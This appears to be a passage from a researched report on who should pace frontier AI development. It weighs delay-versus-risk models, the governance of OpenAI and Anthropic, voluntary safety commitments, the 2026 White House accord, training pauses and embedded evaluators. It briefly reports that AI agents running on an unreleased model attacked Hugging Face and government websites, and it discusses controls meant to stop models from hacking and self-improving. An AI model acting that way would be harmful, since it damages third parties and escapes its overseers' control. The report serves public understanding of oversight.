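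Delay nevertheless leads to deaths. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), however, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. This is a reason not to rush reviews, but the overall gain came from giving the regulator more staff, and drugs still needed approval.

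Caution has saved lives too. Before the 1962 amendments, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey held up the sedative thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the company's evidence. Her delay spared most American families from a drug that injured about 10,000 babies in other countries. An accident with frontier AI might also be harder to contain than a bad drug, which harms mainly the people who take it and which a regulator can withdraw.

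### How much safety a year's delay must buy

For AI, the same comparison is between the number of people who would die during a delay and how much the delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. The other figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, and that each person saved would live ten more years. A one-year delay would then lead to 31 million more deaths and the loss of 310 million years of life. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill everyone, with an average loss of 40 years each, or 328 billion years in all. The first loss is about 0.09% of the second, so the delay would save more years of life than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.09 percentage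 points, for example from 10% to 9.9%.

Other assumptions change the answer.

| What counts | Reduction in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI halves deaths, and each person saved gains 10 years | 0.09 percentage points |
| The same, and AI also raises everyone's income by 10% | 0.14 points |
| AI ends ageing, so everyone alive could gain centuries | 0.76 points |
| As in the first row, but a catastrophe is ten times as bad because it also prevents future lives | 0.009 points |

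The income figure uses the economist Charles Jones's estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In the third row, a person who dies during the delay loses as many centuries of life as one who dies in the catastrophe, so the answer is the share of people who die each year.

All these thresholds are small for anyone who puts the risk at 10%, since even in the third row a delay would only need to lower it to 9.2%. But someone who puts the risk at 0.05% would reject the delay in the first three rows, because it would have to remove more risk than exists. The weakest point in the calculation is that nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. It could reduce it by several percentage points if researchers use the time well, or not at all if they don't. The risk could even rise if less careful developers caught up.

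### Whose lives count, and how much risk they accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-off risk of human extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

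| γ | Highest acceptable risk for faster growth alone | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The ceiling explains why the figures fall so sharply. When γ is 2, a year of life at today's American income is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and a year with unlimited income is worth only 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, instant unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Since ordinary growth would provide half the gain anyway, the limit is 1 in 14, or about 7%. The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer lives, so the acceptable risk rises again if AI also reduces deaths.

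Jones does not recommend any of these figures. He notes that poorer people would accept larger gambles than richer people, and that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. In his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to allow for pauses, and after a correction to the code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

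The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the race model described earlier, gives a stronger argument for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient considering dangerous surgery for severe heart disease. Without the surgery, the disease will eventually kill the patient. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, going ahead raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

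This figure compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is often a few months or years. The delay is short if safety research advances very quickly, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects this research to go fastest once people can study the finished system, so in his models the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment.

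Bostrom's timing model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It uses the same annual risk of death for everyone, one in 40, but only about one person in 130 dies each year. Most people alive today would survive a wait of several years, so the best delay for the whole population is likely longer than he calculates.

A larger objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk, as the last row of the break-even table illustrates. Bostrom acknowledges this limit. A note introducing an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that any overall judgement would need to include other important factors, and the paper says its analysis does not imply particular policies.

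People alive today would not agree on a launch date either. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young people with comfortable lives. Yet Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who gives his age as 58, says Bostrom is defending an acceleration that is "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people differ about the size of the risk and care about others besides themselves.

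These models show why technical expertise is not enough to decide the pace. Engineers may be best placed to estimate the chance of an accident, but their training gives them no special authority on how much future people matter or how much risk a stranger should bear. A company that sets the pace answers those questions for everyone. Even Bostrom's preferred strategy depends on a pause just when launching would be most profitable, and he notes that safety tests help only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

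### The precautionary principle

The main rival to permissionless innovation is the precautionary principle. Under its weaker form, set out in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require innovators to show that an activity is safe before they start it. For example, a rule might bar companies from training a larger model until they can prove it safe.

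Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone because it forbids every option. Regulation and inaction both create risks. If AI could cure diseases, a ban might lead to deaths, so the principle, applied consistently, would forbid the ban as well. In his view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

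Bostrom lists ways a pause on AI could create such risks. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability could jump suddenly when it ended, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. A pause that came too early might also make people unwilling to accept one later, when it would do more good. Most of these dangers depend on how governments design and enforce a pause, so they are a stronger argument against a careless pause than against pausing at all.

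Sunstein's objection still leaves room for some regulation. For possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, he proposes a narrower rule that gives special weight to avoiding the worst outcome while taking account of the downsides of doing so. Frontier AI plausibly qualifies, since informed people disagree widely about the chance of disaster. Under such a rule, companies might remain free to release ordinary products but need permission for the few training runs most likely to create new dangers.

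### Whether capability sets the pace

Another reason to resist limits on AI development is that they may target the wrong stage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study the effects of AI, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that when society feels the effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

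Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. A faster model would do little for patients until someone found a way to speed up testing without making it less safe. If they are right, much of the benefit that Jones and Bostrom attribute to rapid progress would arrive late anyway, so a short delay in capability would do less harm. The delay would also offer less protection, because society already has some time to adjust as AI spreads.

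The three also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. They see a "growing chasm" between its results on tasks with easily checked answers and those on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had written.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society resilient enough to withstand harmful uses of AI, even when dangerous models are widely available. Much of that work falls to governments, hospitals and other organisations that do not build AI. Kapoor and colleagues do not argue for leaving matters to companies, and they accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object when preserving existing arrangements becomes the goal.

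Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes to medicine or employment. It is less reassuring about models that do damage before anyone adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so cautious customers or hospital procedures could not have slowed them down. If AI began to automate its own development, that could also happen inside one company, where the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest.

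## Can a company's legal structure put safety ahead of profit?

If the most dangerous work can happen inside one company before any customer sees it, that company's board may be the only body able to stop it. Most boards answer to shareholders, but OpenAI and Anthropic both chose unusual legal structures so that their boards would also have to serve a public mission.

### What directors owe, and to whom

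Directors of an American company have fiduciary duties, which legally require them to make informed decisions and to put the company and its shareholders ahead of their own interests. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where courts take the shareholders' benefit to mean the long-run value of their shares. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the two controlling owners of Craigslist, a small-ads site, had adopted to keep it a community service. eBay, a minority shareholder, had challenged the measure, and the court ruled that the owners had chosen to run a for-profit company and were bound by the duties that come with one.

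In 2024 the same court dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta. He argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage the company did to the wider economy, where he had other investments. The judge held that directors owe their duties to shareholders only as investors in that one company. Those duties therefore don't cover harm to the wider economy, even when the company's own shareholders bear part of it.

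Directors have more freedom in practice than these cases suggest. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors who inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and act in good faith. A board that delays a model can say that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and a judge will almost certainly accept this. The board faces legal trouble only if it admits to giving up shareholders' money for the good of others.

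A public benefit corporation removes that difficulty. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public purpose stated in its charter. In the earlier example, releasing a model early earned a firm $1 billion and imposed $5 billion of expected harm on society. Directors of a public benefit corporation could openly give that harm as their reason to wait. But the law would rarely require them to wait, because it accepts any informed and disinterested balance that a person of sound judgement could approve.

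Enforcement is weak too. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so its listing made a lawsuit much easier to bring. But people hurt by an accident cannot use this law unless they own shares, and few shareholders would sue to demand less profit. A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, this has taken only a simple majority of votes in Delaware, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, a benefit corporation in Nevada, dropped the status in 2024.

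### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap addressed who would own the gains if AI transformed the economy. It did little to affect the pace of development, because investors far below the cap had as much reason to want more profit as ordinary shareholders.

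On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

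The record does not clearly show that OpenAI's board was defending safety and lost to financial interests when it dismissed Sam Altman, though many people remember it that way. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Nobody had asked the staff to accept a delay for safety, so their revolt is poor evidence of how they would react to one. It is better evidence of the limits of legal power, because the board had every right to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out once almost all the staff were ready to leave.

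The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She had her own conduct to defend, but if she was right, the board that controlled OpenAI had no chance to consider the company's most important release in advance.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, the nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's powers and spent its money on causes such as health care and education. OpenAI could proceed only without objections from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, who protect the assets of charities. In October 2025, after a Delaware review that lasted more than a year, both allowed a revised plan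 to go ahead.

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation without a cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation oversees the company but now also has a financial interest in its growth, because it gains from any rise in the share price, whereas before it stood to gain most if profits became enormous. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts verified that AGI had arrived, whichever came first.

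In return, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this as the most important concession, and it goes well beyond the balancing that Delaware law normally requires. However, the agreement leaves room for argument about what counts as a safety decision. It does not expressly cover lobbying, for example, and a company could describe the start date of a training run as a research matter.

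The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group first assesses the risks and makes recommendations, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision. The foundation could also replace the company's directors, who could dismiss Altman. The attorneys general meet regularly with OpenAI, must get 21 days' notice of any change that would restrict the foundation's powers, and can go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms.

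Much depends on whether the overseers are separate from the people they oversee. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was one. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

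The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business. There is still no well-known case of the committee stopping a release that management wanted. OpenAI presented its pauses in August and September 2026 as the company's own decisions, so they don't settle the matter. If the committee never has to overrule management, it may be weak, or management may be anticipating its objections.

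Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and Altman to enforce its original mission, claiming that they had betrayed a charity. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. For now, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear power to hold OpenAI to its mission.

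### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding and has never had a nonprofit parent. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust's special Class T share lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how that number was to grow over time, and it is now four of seven. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees.

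The trust has been slow to use its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, traces who elected each director. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026, only weeks after another had joined, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust was created to outvote management, but the empty seat left it without a majority. The board then had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter at the time Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

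Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a structure that keeps the trust and adds a second special share, Class F. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together. Employees receive a third type, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Investors who buy ordinary shares therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote together.

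This protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but not from the founders' interest in its success. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Their special share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace the whole board at once.

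It is harder to establish who can change the trust's powers. When Anthropic created the trust, it included a failsafe that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter those powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. That protects the company if the trustees are incompetent, but it also lets the people the trust is supposed to restrain remove the restraint if they agree among themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that outsiders could not check such rules until days before the filing, because Anthropic had not disclosed them.

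The trustees can't delay a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can influence pace only by choosing directors and giving advice. The prospectus is also unclear about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board.

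Most of the overseers are not specialists in AI. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The overseers may still be good at noticing when managers avoid a question, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff, or on embedded evaluators, to tell them which questions to ask.

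### How the two structures compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The foundation appoints all of them | The trust appoints four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who can dismiss them | The foundation | The trust can dismiss its own four |
| Who can halt a release | The chief executive decides first, and the foundation's safety committee can overrule him | Management, or the board under its general authority |
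| Who sees inside information | The safety committee, and the attorneys general at regular meetings | The directors, while the trustees receive advance notice of certain major actions |
| Who has used the power | The old board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back | The trust has appointed directors, but has no publicly known dismissal or blocked release |

OpenAI's written rules are stronger than Anthropic's. They name a body that can stop a release, require directors to ignore profit in safety decisions, and give public officials a way to enforce both. Anthropic has no similar obligations to an attorney general because it was never a charity. But Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business than OpenAI's foundation, which owns a large stake in the company and shares most of its directors.

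Anthropic has weakened that separation in one respect. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is exempt from this rule because the trust controls its board, and the company has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

### When staff and investors can leave

Critics of such structures conclude from Altman's return that an AI company's value lies mostly in its researchers and its access to computing. If staff can join a rival and investors can fund one, a board that angers them will control very little, whatever powers its charter gives it.

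Defenders can reply that dismissing a popular chief executive is a board's most drastic step, and that most decisions about pace cost staff much less. Suppose an employee owns $5 million of shares and would lose $1 million by moving to a rival. If a dismissal threatened to halve the company's value, staying could cost the employee $2.5 million, so the employee would have a financial reason to leave or threaten to. The employee would stay through a one-month delay that lowered the value by 2%, because staying would cost only $100,000. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a committee might safely postpone a release even if it could never remove Altman.

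The reply works for short delays, but at 2% a month, a halt of more than ten months would cost this employee over $1 million and make leaving worthwhile again. A board would therefore have the least practical power to impose the long halts that the most serious dangers might require. The board also needs to hear about a problem while a short delay can still fix it. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring wrote to top executives, and a committee that relies on those executives for information might never see such a warning.

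Employees stay or leave for reasons besides money. Some employees who have called for an international slowdown might leave a company that overruled its safety committee. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, it gave staff almost no explanation. A board that published its evidence of danger might keep the support of many employees. At Anthropic, employees' votes on changes to the company's structure could then help protect its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

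Investors have less influence over a listed company than over one that still needs funding. When a shareholder sells, another investor buys the shares and the company loses no cash. Anthropic raised so much before and during its listing that it could ignore unhappy shareholders for some time, although a low share price would make it harder to pay staff in shares. OpenAI still needs private investors, who could refuse to invest.

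The threat to leave also depends on what rivals are doing. If every leading company had to observe the same ten-month halt, each would lose less ground, and researchers who wanted to go faster would have fewer places to go.

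## Do voluntary promises slow companies down?

The leading companies could all join the same halt without a law if each promised to and kept its word. They have made many safety promises since 2023, and researchers have checked how well the companies kept some of them.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Nine more joined over the next year. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models for dangers before release, to publish reports on what the models could do, and to protect model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief could use to run the model. None of the eight promises limited how fast a company could train or release anything.

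In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a rubric based on the promises to score the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was little more than half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company did nothing, because a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

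The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to limiting the pace of development. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had named a capability level at which it would pause development, and a promise to pause means little without one. The study graded only the documents, not whether companies followed them.

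A company could launch a model before keeping even a modest promise about it. Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report with each significant new model, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety information about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental.

### Promising to pause if a model is unsafe

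A company can make its promise more precise by deciding in advance which test result will make it stop. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed doing this across the industry. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, other developers would pause related work, and nobody would resume until adequate safeguards were in place.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, bound only Anthropic. It sorted models into safety levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each level required stronger safeguards than the one below. If a model became dangerous enough for the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. Anthropic could therefore go as fast as it liked, as long as its safety work kept up.

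The policy changed how Anthropic released models. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with safeguards from the third level, including stricter controls on help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But the policy is not publicly known to have stopped a training run.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of its safety goals. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without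 comparable ones.

These exceptions make sense if one company's restraint would only let a less careful developer take the lead. But they apply when a rival is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to skip a promised pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is leading and how large the risk is.

### Amodei's three steps

Seven months after that revision, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In September he argued that current models are different, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

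Embedded evaluators would be outside assessors working permanently inside every frontier company. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they could verify whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

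Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination needs government support because of antitrust law.

Under global coordination, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, especially China's, and would have to find ways to verify those agreements.

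Amodei's figures imply that democracies cannot gain two years by themselves. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China. Amodei later wrote that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Any further time would require China to slow down too, or measures such as export controls to hold it back.

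The heads of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours, but only Altman made a specific promise. In a post reproduced in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026), he said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote only that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said "the details need working through".

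Altman had already talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training could have freed chips for paying customers, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want one. David Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

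### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

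1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

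The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. None of the four layers limits the speed of development or specifies a finding that should halt it, so a company could comply fully and still train its next model as fast as it can.

The accord has no legal force either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump, who called it morally binding, said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

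Still, the accord went further than some of the endorsements two weeks earlier. Google and xAI have now promised outside assessment, which neither Hassabis nor Musk had offered in his post. But the accord lets each company choose its own evaluator and does not require the company to give that evaluator employee-like access.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that they had halted some of their work.

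| Company and announcement | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | Reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement | The same |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | Until the company was "confident" in new safeguards | Product launches |
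| Anthropic, November 30 | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Other research and sales of existing models |

The companies made all of these decisions themselves. OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble, first at Hugging Face and then on government websites. Condon dates the first halt to July, a month before OpenAI described it in detail. Heath reports that the company also moved resources to safety work in August. In September, OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

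These pauses affected training more than deployment. Four days after the September disclosure, OpenAI held its annual developer conference, where, according to Basu, it introduced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. It launched GPT-6.2 later that autumn.

A promise played some part in the August pause, since early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This is better evidence for voluntary frameworks than anything in the White House or Seoul scores, because a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance contributed to the pause. But the attack on Hugging Face happened at about the same time, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough to cause it.

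*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei attributing Anthropic's delay to a new, higher standard for alignment and for the security of the model's weights. The delay did not follow an accident, and Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in general releases, but Amodei's passage on the delay mentions only pretraining.

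Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is less impressive compared with Anthropic's own speed. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, so a year would bring as much progress as 104 weeks at the old pace. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the year would still bring 92 weeks' worth. The true slowdown is probably smaller because, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes, the rest of Anthropic's research can continue during the delay.

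ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have lifted the shares, but the announcement did not cause a sell-off.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure to keep up in the race. He says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

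The table shows how such a wait limits recursive self-improvement if work on each generation begins only when the previous model is available to help.

| Length of wait | Generations a year if each takes 90 days to build | Most generations a year, however fast the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | No limit |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 26 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 4 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference when a new generation arrives every three months, and even less if staff use the older model in the meantime. The wait would matter more if AI could build its own successor in days. Even then, the 14-day rule would allow 26 generations a year, which is probably too many for anyone to study properly, while the 60-day wait would allow six.

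### Whether evaluators can check their hosts

A rival or regulator would need someone inside Anthropic to confirm that it keeps these promises. On October 15 the company said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators.

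Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent on a nonprofit salary. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects evaluators either to take jobs there or to be outmatched by the people who do. He thinks the result will resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

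*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts no cash from AI companies but does accept free use of their models, which is worth a great deal of money. Some of its funding may trace back to investors in Anthropic, although Gyges admits that this is partly a guess. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

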